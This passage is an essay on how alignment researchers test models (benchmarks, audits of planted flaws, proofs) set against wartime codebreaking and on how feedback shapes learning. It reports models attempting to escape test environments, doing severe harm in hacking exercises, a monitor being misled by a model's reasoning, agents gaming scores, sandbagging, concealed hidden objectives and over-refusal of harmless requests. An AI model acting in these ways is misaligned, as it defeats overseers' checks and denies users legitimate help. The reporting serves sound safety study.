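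A shared assumption like the one in the ten-test example then appeared in practice. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's reasoning and actions, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the record of the break-in, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers gave it only the actions, it flagged about half. The company's first analysis in July had relied on the same reasoning and reached much the same conclusion.

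### From one model to the next

Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test alignment methods reliably on models weaker than people, partly because those models often write down what they intend or deceive in obvious ways. It is harder to know what will still hold for a stronger model. Anthropic ran two of its simulated scenarios on eight of its models, which gives some idea of how well one result predicts the next. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action in the first scenario, a hacking exercise, and attempts to break out of the test environment during ordinary programming work in the second.

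| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Attempted escape in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts fell steadily from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 but rose to 59% with Mythos 5, when a researcher following the trend might have expected fewer. The share of hacking runs with severe harm also rose, from 39% to 82%. Mythos 5.1, the direct successor, made no escape attempts but still did severe harm in 33% of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order, because an automated auditor improvises each scenario and pushes the model to misbehave. Even so, the changes in severe harm are too large to ignore, and nobody has fully explained them.

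These figures weaken the case for letting a good result on one model stand in for a test of the next, although they do not support the idea that alignment simply gets worse as models get stronger. Fixing one failure also may not prevent similar ones. Anthropic's alignment researchers report substantial progress on their original blackmail scenarios, but in other simulated workplaces they found models altering records, hiding a code change and steering a human colleague.

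None of this addresses the case that worries Yudkowsky most, a system that behaves well because it is waiting. In the four break-ins, the models pursued their tasks recklessly and openly, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. Studying such failures can teach developers a great deal about recklessness but little about a system that is waiting, so anyone who expects that kind of system will find the 2026 evidence mostly irrelevant. Those who expect future failures to resemble the present ones, but in more capable systems, have reason to be encouraged by how much a few months of investigation uncovered.

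## Substitute tests built by alignment researchers

Nobody can safely release a dangerous model just to see what it does, so alignment researchers have built other tests. They score models on fixed sets of questions, have investigators look for faults, plant faults to see whether the investigators find them, and prove theorems about simplified systems. Most of these tests give a result within hours or days, but it is less clear what the result implies about a powerful model in real use.

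### Benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's responses. MASK, a benchmark for deception, compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answer under pressure, such as from a user who wants a different answer. The model counts as lying if it contradicts itself. A perfect score shows that the model kept to its own beliefs on those questions, under those kinds of pressure. It does not show whether the model would lie for reasons of its own. UK AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and considers them much harder to design than tests of ability, because they must establish what a model will do given the chance, not just what it can do.

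Because a benchmark gives a number quickly, researchers can use it to improve a model by trial and error, much as radar engineers used detection range. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far AI agents could get this way. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user who is wrong
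- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- concealing uncertainty
- power seeking
- reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored
- social bias
- privacy violations
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request
- prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material the model is reading

The models to be repaired were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, invented training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored the model. The agents could work for up to 48 hours.

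The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results, which falls sharply if any one result is low. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%. If it made no improvement on one of them, it would score zero.

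The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only about 26% for sycophancy. Chen and Wen's team then applied tests that the agents had not been able to optimise for. The first was a set of benchmarks, one for each failure, that the agents never saw. The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also used Petri, a behavioural audit tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test, and another scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure, at each of three conversation lengths.

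These are real improvements, but the held-out tests were less demanding than they might sound. Each tested the same kind of failure in a new setting. The deception test measured lying under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a different mechanism, which a fix for lying under pressure might not affect. They also checked that training had not badly damaged the models' general abilities, but this check could catch only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and a method passed unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. They did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

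### The agents and the 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to write a training method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

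But the people never saw a score. They submitted a plan that somebody else implemented, and they could not correct mistakes. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Leaving those three out raises the agents' average to 8.6 hours. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts per failure, and the best of 150 scores is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. With roughly four human ideas per failure, the best score would be only about three points too high.

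Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. Another of their experiments suggests that the agents' advantage probably came more from repeated scoring than from better first ideas. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would when asked plainly.

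A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved methods. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to win could tamper with the scoring or hide its cheating better.

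### Improving the score without fixing the fault

Honest optimisation can also fail to generalise. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that supposedly measured the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and left the model worse than before training on the other (−11.9%).

They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks they weren't optimised for. Some methods scored well because the model had learned to refuse more. In the worst case, it complied with only 6% of harmless requests. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring method closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner, but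 the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

A radar engineer could make a similar mistake by lowering the alarm threshold, which raises the hit rate without improving the radar. Using several benchmarks and checking for excessive refusals makes such shortcuts harder, but only the ones somebody has anticipated.

Even a good set of benchmarks may stop being informative near the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on four deception methods of different rank. On a scale where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5, the worst method 8.1, a middling one 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner therefore showed no improvement over the middling method in the audit. Four methods are too few to establish why. The benchmarks may have stopped tracking deception, or such small models may have had little room left to improve.

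Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks, while just two benchmarks look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. 68% rely on a single exchange with the model, although many real uses involve long conversations or tasks. Only 38% tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or some other outside standard, so a benchmark for "harm" may measure little more than its designers' idea of harm. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call the counts indicative, but the imbalance is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

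They also found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which can badly misrepresent how often a failure will happen in practice. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But in a large collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about one self-harm failure in every 90,000 total requests and one sexual content failure in every 110, a difference of about 800 times. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, but it does not match their inputs.) This calculation still leaves out how much harm each failure does.

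Behavioural audits such as Petri avoid some of these problems, because the auditor can invent new situations and follow up on suspicious answers. But the result depends on the auditor. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* describes a comparison of two models on Norwegian public-service tasks. A weak auditor missed problems, while a very strong one pushed both models' scores towards zero and hid the differences between them. An audit score is therefore useful for comparing models under the same auditor, but it does not measure how safe a model is.

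### Planted flaws

Testing how good an audit is requires models whose faults are already known. Africa and Mani (2026) explain in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that researchers often do not know the ground truth when misalignment occurs naturally. Researchers can create a known ground truth by deliberately training a fault into a model. Norman Mackworth did much the same when he scheduled the double steps in his Clock Test.

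In a blind audit, investigators examine a model with a planted flaw without knowing what the flaw is, and the researchers score whether the investigators identify it. Success is evidence about the investigators and their tools, but not direct evidence about the next model a developer plans to release.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the automated grader that scored its answers in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then audited the model without being told its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This showed that an audit could work on a model trained to conceal what it was doing. But three successes in four tries are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the teams could not repeat the exercise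 once they knew the answer.

AuditBench, the most extensive successor from 2026, makes the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 flaws, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They used two methods to plant each flaw and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its flaw. It did this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

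The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less, though they sometimes provided a crucial hint. On one group of models, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16, but in eight when a tool had pointed it towards AI policy.

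Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaws from documents describing them. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer who tested its auditors only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate them.

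AuditBench's scoring is also generous, since an investigator that names nine imaginary faults and one real one gets full credit. It measures something like a radar operator's hit rate and barely penalises false alarms. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up all ten suspicions. False leads were a problem even in the experiment. One tool meant to make models more honest often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and success fell to 22.3%.

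In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) directly tested for false alarms in detecting sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team at AISI and its partners trained some models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team confirm that the ability was still there. It gave harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team then had to work out which models were sandbagging. It misjudged most of the models and at first suspected every harmless one, largely because of those habits.

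When Taylor and colleagues let the investigators train the models, training on a single correct example of a test answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so the investigators still could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. This training may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to measure what a model can do.

Anthropic has also tried this kind of test on a lighter version of the audit it performs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed three models trained to sabotage the company's work with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. On its own, the auditor exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it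 when summarising thousands of conversations.

Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result shows that the audit can catch a model that does not try to avoid detection. This is useful because an audit that failed this test would be hard to trust with subtler sabotage.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models given extra training on narrow subjects. They fed unrelated web text to each model and its original version, and compared the two models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The average difference often revealed the subject of the extra training. When they amplified this difference in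 a model with false beliefs about baking, it began to mention cakes in unrelated answers.

An AI investigator with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the purpose of the training as one that could only talk to the models. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from training on too many similar examples, because mixing in unrelated text removed most of them. An investigator who learned on such models might get good at spotting a side effect of how researchers plant flaws.

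Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to plant habits more naturally. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food or a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. In some models they worked the quirk into data from the original training instead of adding it in a separate stage afterwards. They also adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and it was often harder to find when planted by the more natural method.

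Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, so audits of planted flaws are not simply too easy. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded one-word answers so strongly that some models would no longer explain their decisions, so investigators lost an obvious source of evidence. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, the models' general abilities mostly recovered. One tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models that had recovered most.

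So the bias can go either way, and nobody knows which effect is larger for the flaws that matter. A 58% success rate on planted flaws therefore doesn't establish a 58% chance of catching a natural one, or even an upper or lower limit on that chance. The evidence is stronger when the same tool succeeds on flaws planted in several different ways.

Anthropic's audit process caught the planted saboteurs in January 2026, but later audits gave no warning of anything as severe as the summer's break-ins. A developer could also give new investigators an older model with a known natural fault and see whether they find it. This would be more realistic than planting a fault, but it would still exclude every fault that nobody has noticed yet.

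### Proof

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, which no number of tests can do. But it is difficult to connect those cases to a real AI system.

A small theorem about an idealised machine, which alignment researchers call the off-switch game, shows how this works. The machine is considering an action worth U to the person it serves. U may be negative, and the machine does not know its value. It has three choices:

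1. It can act immediately, and expect the average value of U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can let the person decide. If the person knows U and permits the action only when U is positive, the outcome is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.

Letting the person decide is never worse than the alternatives. It replaces every bad outcome with zero and leaves the good ones unchanged, so the average outcome is at least zero and at least the average of U. A machine whose only goal is the person's benefit therefore has no incentive to resist being switched off.

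Suppose U is 10 with 60% probability and −10 with 40% probability. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and letting the person decide is worth 6 if the person is always right. If the person is wrong 30% of the time, letting them decide is worth 3. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting immediately, and above 40% the machine does better to ignore the person. If the machine is already certain that U is positive, it gains nothing by asking, even if the person is always right.

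If its assumptions hold, the theorem's conclusion must be true, and working through the theorem shows which assumptions matter. But it cannot show that a trained model aims for what is best for the person, or that its aims are simple enough to describe with one number. Researchers have to judge both from other evidence, such as the benchmarks and audits already described.

Codebreaking has an example of the same gap. Shannon proved that a random key as long as the message makes a cipher unbreakable, provided nobody reuses the key. If operators reuse it, as they sometimes did with Tunny keys, the proof is still correct but no longer applies.

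Researchers can also prove things about an actual model, since a trained model is a mathematical function. They might show that a small network controlling a heater never sets it above 30 degrees for any input within a certain range. For a system that talks to people, the harder step is to say what to prove, because "never deceives anyone" is not as easy to express as a formula as a temperature limit is. Any such formula would be another proxy, and people would have to judge what it left out.

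### Compared with a decryption and a radar trial

The table compares these tests with the wartime checks on the three properties introduced at the start. The last column covers only the attempt, before anyone relies on the result.

| Check | Validity | Feedback delay | Harm from a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial decryption with a complete key | Very high if the text is much longer than the unicity distance | Minutes | A little lost time |
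| Radar trial with a known aircraft | High for detecting similar aircraft in similar conditions; lower for false alarms and tired operators | Usually the same day | Some flying time |
| Benchmark | Good for the cases tested; poor for unlisted faults, and lower once someone optimises the score | About an hour or less for a small model | A little computing time |
| Behavioural audit | Better for unexpected behaviour, but dependent on the auditor and weak if the model recognises the test | Hours to days | Computing time and staff time, if the test environment is secure |
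| Audit of a planted flaw | High for whether investigators found that flaw; uncertain for natural flaws | Hours to weeks | Investigators' time |
| Proof | Complete for the idealised system; dependent on judgement for a real one | Short for checking a formal proof; possibly years for finding one | Researchers' time |

Alignment researchers can get results nearly as quickly and cheaply as the wartime recruits did, at least from benchmarks, but their tests are less valid. A false pass is also more dangerous. A codebreaker who accepted a wrong key would usually discover the mistake when trying to read the next message. A radar set that passed its trial and then missed a U-boat could cost lives, but crews would keep using radar, and its failures could eventually reveal the problem. An AI developer can also learn from failures in real use, but only if the first serious one is not a catastrophe.

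## How feedback affects the speed at which newcomers learn

A beginner at darts throws, sees where the dart lands and adjusts the next throw. After a few hundred throws the darts land closer to the target, even if the player cannot explain what has changed. If the player cannot see the board and a friend waits until the end of the week to report where every dart landed, the player will have forgotten how each throw felt and can make little use of the report. If the friend instead calls out each result at once but always names a spot ten centimetres to the left of the true one, the player will soon learn to miss to the right.

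Newcomers learn more slowly when feedback comes late, and they learn the wrong thing when it is incorrect. Mistakes themselves do little harm if the learner is then corrected. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024), in the *British Journal of Educational Psychology*, report that later studies of corrected errors have not supported the fear of early learning theorists such as B. F. Skinner that people would entrench their errors by making them.

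### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting mistakes in professional judgement, while Gary Klein studied what experts do well, starting with fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have long practice in it with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

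Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults. A share trader has no such cues to learn, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

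A regular environment can still involve luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their chances. A cipher machine is more regular than poker because the same setting always turns the same message into the same ciphertext.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing professions. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise in astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Professions differ in many ways besides feedback, including who joins them, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of feedback. Nurses, physicians and auditors are more informative cases because they appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be expert at checking the money owed to a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Since the same person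 does both, the difference probably lies in the tasks. Kahneman and Klein think most professional skill is uneven in this way.

Feedback cannot create a skill where there is no pattern to learn. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school sent back statistics showing that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

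### Kind and wicked settings

Kahneman and Klein repeat the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the people he suspected. His feedback was regular and seemed to confirm a rare talent.

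Hogarth calls a setting like this *wicked*, and calls a setting *kind* if it teaches the right lesson. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of a kind setting, a weather forecaster who gets accurate and timely feedback. Hogarth contrasts her with an emergency room physician, who may never learn what became of a patient.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) give a more exact definition in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. People acquire information in one setting and apply it in another. The environment is kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they do not. Fast, perfectly accurate feedback can therefore still mislead. Someone who learns to drive on dry roads finds out at once how long the car takes to stop, but may then brake far too late on ice.

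Alignment researchers face this kind of mismatch whenever they practise on small models and apply what they learn to much more capable ones. It can appear even between two tests of the same small model. In one case, AI agents optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark and gained almost nothing on the others.

People can sometimes improve the feedback they learn from. In December 1942 Bletchley assigned the mathematician Max Newman to develop machines to find the starting positions of Tunny's wheels. The first machines arrived in April 1943, according to the *General Report on Tunny* (2001), a transcription of the internal history by Good and colleagues. The machines read each message from punched paper tape. If the tape had one letter too many or too few in the middle, the run would almost certainly fail, however sound the method. Newman's staff did not at first realise how much checking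 mattered, and they later blamed incorrect tapes for much of their poor early record. They began to make every tape twice, independently, and compare the copies. After that, a failed run was better evidence about the method or the message.

### What late and wrong results cost

Suppose a newcomer has a rule of thumb for predicting which experiments will work and wants to know whether to keep it. A good rule is right 70% of the time, and a worthless one is right 50% of the time. In Turing's units, each correct prediction adds about 1.5 decibans to the case for the rule, and each wrong one subtracts about 2.2. A good rule gains only about 0.36 decibans per prediction on average, so the newcomer needs about 28 results to gain ten decibans.

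Now suppose one result in five, chosen at random, is wrong. The good rule then seems to be right only 62% of the time, and the newcomer needs about 79 results to gather the same ten decibans of evidence.

| Time between results | All results correct | One in five wrong at random |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 4 weeks | 11 weeks |
| A week | 6 months | 18 months |
| Three months | 7 years | 20 years |

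The table assumes that a newcomer makes one prediction at a time. One who follows ten projects at once learns faster, much as Coastal Command's researchers did by pooling the records of many attacks.

More results can overcome random errors but not a consistent bias. If a check always approves the rule's recommendation, as the physician's did, each result makes the learner more confident but no more accurate. Quick feedback then makes the learner sure of the wrong answer sooner.

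Delayed feedback can also distort a learner's confidence. Kahneman thinks that financial professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get ample feedback on short-term judgements, which makes them confident. Feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so it does little to reduce that confidence when they move on to long-term questions. If he is right, people who are visibly improving at one part of a job are especially likely to overrate the rest of their work.

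Learners may also stop adjusting once feedback ends. In one experiment in *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, participants got feedback on only the first ten trials, which were among the easier ones. The researchers suggest that participants may have kept their first rules because they saw no need to change them or had no basis for doing so. This was their explanation for an unexpected result, and they did not test it directly.

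The size of the penalty for a mistake also affects how well people learn. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) ran five experiments in which people learned to make the same kind of decision repeatedly. They varied how many points people lost for straying from the best choice, and people did best when the penalty was moderate. Incentives improved performance when the penalties were light but not when they were heavy. One plausible reason is that a very light penalty makes a bad choice look much like a good one, while a very heavy one discourages people from trying anything new. The experiments involved only small losses in a laboratory, so they are a loose guide to work in which a mistake could kill people.

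### Wartime training, task by task

Wartime training ranged from a few days of watching somebody else to many years of practice.

| Work | Training | What exposed a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a bombe | A short spell under supervision | The trainer standing alongside |
| Making menus and testing stops in Hut 6 | Two weeks | The typed message, within minutes |
| Operating the Tunny machines | Up to two weeks, with voluntary classes later | Supervisors and routine checks |
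| Reading military Japanese | About six months | The teacher, then the sense of the messages |
| Identifying an unfamiliar cipher | Years of varied work | Often nothing for months |

Ann Mitchell joined Hut 6 in September 1943 with a mathematics degree from Oxford. After two weeks of "school" she began turning other people's guesses at German text into menus for the bombes. She also helped test promising stops, which she remembered as "nonsense going in and German coming out", one letter at a time. She later became a head of shift.

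The first group of Americans to join Hut 6 had also taken a two-week course from John Herivel that September, and one of them then taught it to the next group. The course prepared them to begin an apprenticeship, and nobody thought it made them masters of codebreaking.

Most bombe operators were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. Joyce Aylard (2018) recalled almost no training. Bletchley Park's *6 facts about the bombe* mentions a hut set aside for training, so the experience must have varied. Ruth Bourne described training in stages at Eastcote, an outstation near London. At first she only watched. Then an experienced operator watched her fit the drums and helped her plug up the back of the machine. Next she ran the whole job under supervision, and then she worked alone. Sheila Ford (2016) found the job hard to understand at first and exasperated her tutors with questions.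 They told her that a mistake could mean torpedoed ships and drowned sailors.

These women had almost no feedback on whether their work had succeeded. Bourne reported good stops by telephone without knowing what they meant. If she was lucky, a petty officer came in later and announced "Job up!", meaning that the codebreakers had what they needed. She didn't learn until many years later, from a radio programme, that people at Bletchley used to cheer a good stop.

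People could learn a wartime job quickly without seeing its final result. Bourne did not see it, but someone who knew the right procedure corrected each step immediately. That was enough because the codebreakers and engineers had already worked out that the procedure led to keys.

The American 6812th took the opposite approach and fully trained its operators, engineers and technicians before they began work. By the end of the war, according to the US Army's *6812th Signal Security Detachment (Prov)* (1945), it was completing about 38% more runs a day than British units with four years' experience. This figure is the unit's own and measures runs, not keys. Differences in the machines or the jobs might explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that long experience of this task gave little advantage.

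The British stations also improved once managers could see where the stations were losing time. From 1943, each station sent in a daily record of its jobs and delays. *The History of Hut 6* attributes much of the later improvement to better communication between sections and to these figures, which kept drawing attention to delays.

Newman's section taught its operators more theory. They worked with Colossus, an electronic machine that found wheel positions by statistics, and BCS reports that Newman gave them mathematics lessons. None of the section's Wrens had studied mathematics at university. They trained for up to two weeks on the teleprinter alphabet and the workings of Tunny, then took a written test. As some of them took on harder work, including finding new wheel patterns, they needed to understand why the methods worked, and the section's research notes were too mathematical to help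 them. In January 1945 a committee of 4 men and 14 Wrens began to organise lectures and seminars outside working hours, and the seminars for Colossus operators were very successful.

The Japanese courses seem to have saved the most time. According to MK Heritage's *Japanese Code School*, the School of Oriental and African Studies told Bletchley it would take five years to train linguists fully. John Tiltman, one of Bletchley's leading codebreakers, had taught himself enough Japanese in six months to work on the ciphers of Japanese military attachés. He persuaded a retired naval officer, Captain Tuck, to teach a six-month course in Bedford, and it went so well that they ran eleven courses.

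But the two figures are for different goals. The five years would have produced fully trained linguists, while the Bedford students needed written Japanese for military purposes. In *Some Reminiscences*, Tiltman admits that he could never remember more than a few of the simplest characters, but he knew many of the four-figure numbers that stood for characters in telegrams, which was more useful to a codebreaker. The Royal Air Force went further and tried to train people in eleven weeks to follow pilots' radio conversations, by playing them recordings all day with a very limited vocabulary. The director said that after the fifth week students were "either carried away screaming or they're nipponified".

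Michael Loewe, a classics student from Oxford, took the first Bedford course and a short course in codebreaking before reaching Bletchley in August 1942, about eight months after his interview. His first task was to search sheets of intercepted messages for features he had been told to look for. Later he worked on the main Japanese naval code, in which every genuine five-figure group was divisible by three. If a group he had recovered was not, either the transmission or his own working contained an error, so he could check his arithmetic long before he could read the message. A random wrong group would pass this test a third of the time, but five independent wrong groups would all pass only once in 243 times.

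There was no short course in identifying a new type of cipher. Tiltman spent more than 30 of his 45 years in the service breaking into systems that nobody had read before. He thought this work needed wide experience and was "much closer to art than to science". The Tunny researchers, most of whom had far less experience, solved an unknown machine, but it took them five months and some luck.

Tiltman's skill did not carry over reliably to designing ciphers. In 1924, when he was still inexperienced, he designed one for the Army in India and convinced himself that it was secure enough. Nobody else was available to check it. The Army had used it for a considerable time before he noticed a flaw while thinking about something else.

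### Other reasons the recruits were quick

Recruiters chose able people. Loewe got his place because the heads of an Oxford and a Cambridge college both put his name forward. Selection surely raised the average ability of recruits, though it was fallible. An applicant who sat beside Loewe at the interview, already writing Chinese characters in a notebook, also got a place and then did not do particularly well. But selection cannot explain why equally able people got results in weeks on one task and waited months for them on another.

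Many supposed newcomers also had relevant experience. Of the first 13 codebreakers in Newman's section, 12 had already worked on ciphers, most of them on Enigma. Only three of the 16 who arrived from August 1944 onwards had cipher experience, though 15 were mathematicians. By then the section had working machines, and new arrivals could learn from experienced colleagues.

The Poles had already solved the hardest part of Hut 6's problem. *The History of Hut 6* lists a reconstructed Enigma received from them before Hut 6 first broke a wartime key, in early 1940. Without knowing the machine's wiring, Herivel and the other early recruits would have been in much the same position as the Tunny researchers. Captured keys are a weaker explanation for Hut 6's success, since they first arrived on a large scale in the summer of 1944, when its codebreakers were already finding hundreds of keys a month.

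The division of labour probably explains most of the very short training times. By 1944 Hut 6 had separate groups for identifying traffic, finding cribs, breaking keys and doing research, and a "Duddery" for messages that would not decode with the expected key. A new arrival had to learn only one of these jobs, next to people who knew it well. Mitchell, who had sometimes worked on the Duddery's kind of message, sat beside a hatch to the room where her colleagues wrote the guesses she used.

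Quick checks partly produced these advantages. Managers can divide a job among strangers more safely if each person can test the work they receive, as the checkers did with bombe stops. An expert at the next desk is a better teacher if they have already used results to correct their own mistakes. Feedback therefore deserves more credit than what is left after counting all the other explanations. However, the two-week courses are poor evidence that feedback alone can turn an outsider into a researcher, because they taught people to carry out methods that others had invented.

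Codebreakers in Newman's section changed jobs every week and took turns at research. Most of their important ideas came from routine work. They wrote these ideas up in shared logs, discussed them at a weekly "Tea Party" and developed them in a later research week. By the time they did research, they had a good deal of practice on problems with clear answers.

### Entering alignment research

Many people now enter alignment research through a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises their project. MATS, one of the best known, runs for roughly three months, and Anthropic's programme for about four. These programmes mainly report papers and jobs as outcomes. Such outcomes are good evidence that a capable newcomer can finish a research project within months, but weaker evidence of how much the training contributed, because the programmes pick strong applicants, many of whom might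 have done well anyway.

Three months is enough time to learn work that gives daily feedback. A newcomer can find out within hours that a training run has crashed, that two parts of a dataset overlap, or that a safety score rose only because the model now refuses harmless requests. Someone who corrects a few such mistakes every day can become a competent experimenter during a single fellowship. This part of alignment research resembles Mitchell's work in Hut 6, and there is no obvious reason for outsiders to learn it more slowly.

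Newcomers get less feedback on how well they choose problems. A fellow who completes one project in three months gets at most one result about whether it was worth doing, and that result might not arrive for years. Based on the figures in the earlier table, someone who got one such result every three months would need seven years to find out whether a rule for choosing projects was any good, even if every result were correct. Newcomers can make progress sooner by working on a problem that a mentor has chosen, but they then get less practice at choosing.

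Interpreting results falls somewhere in between. In about 1935 Tiltman was working on Japanese military messages made up of four-figure groups. He identified some of the numbers, found that they fell into a sensible order and used that order to recover more. His recoveries were correct and he had got quite far, but he thought he was breaking a Japanese code. A friend who knew Chinese convinced him that he was reconstructing the Chinese Telegraph Code, a published list that anybody could use to send Chinese characters by telegram.

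An alignment researcher can make the same sort of mistake, for example by correctly measuring that a model contradicts itself less often and concluding that it has become more honest. Further experiments sometimes expose such an error quickly, as they did with Anthropic's first explanation of the 2026 break-ins. But researchers can't run such experiments to check a conclusion about a model that does not exist yet.

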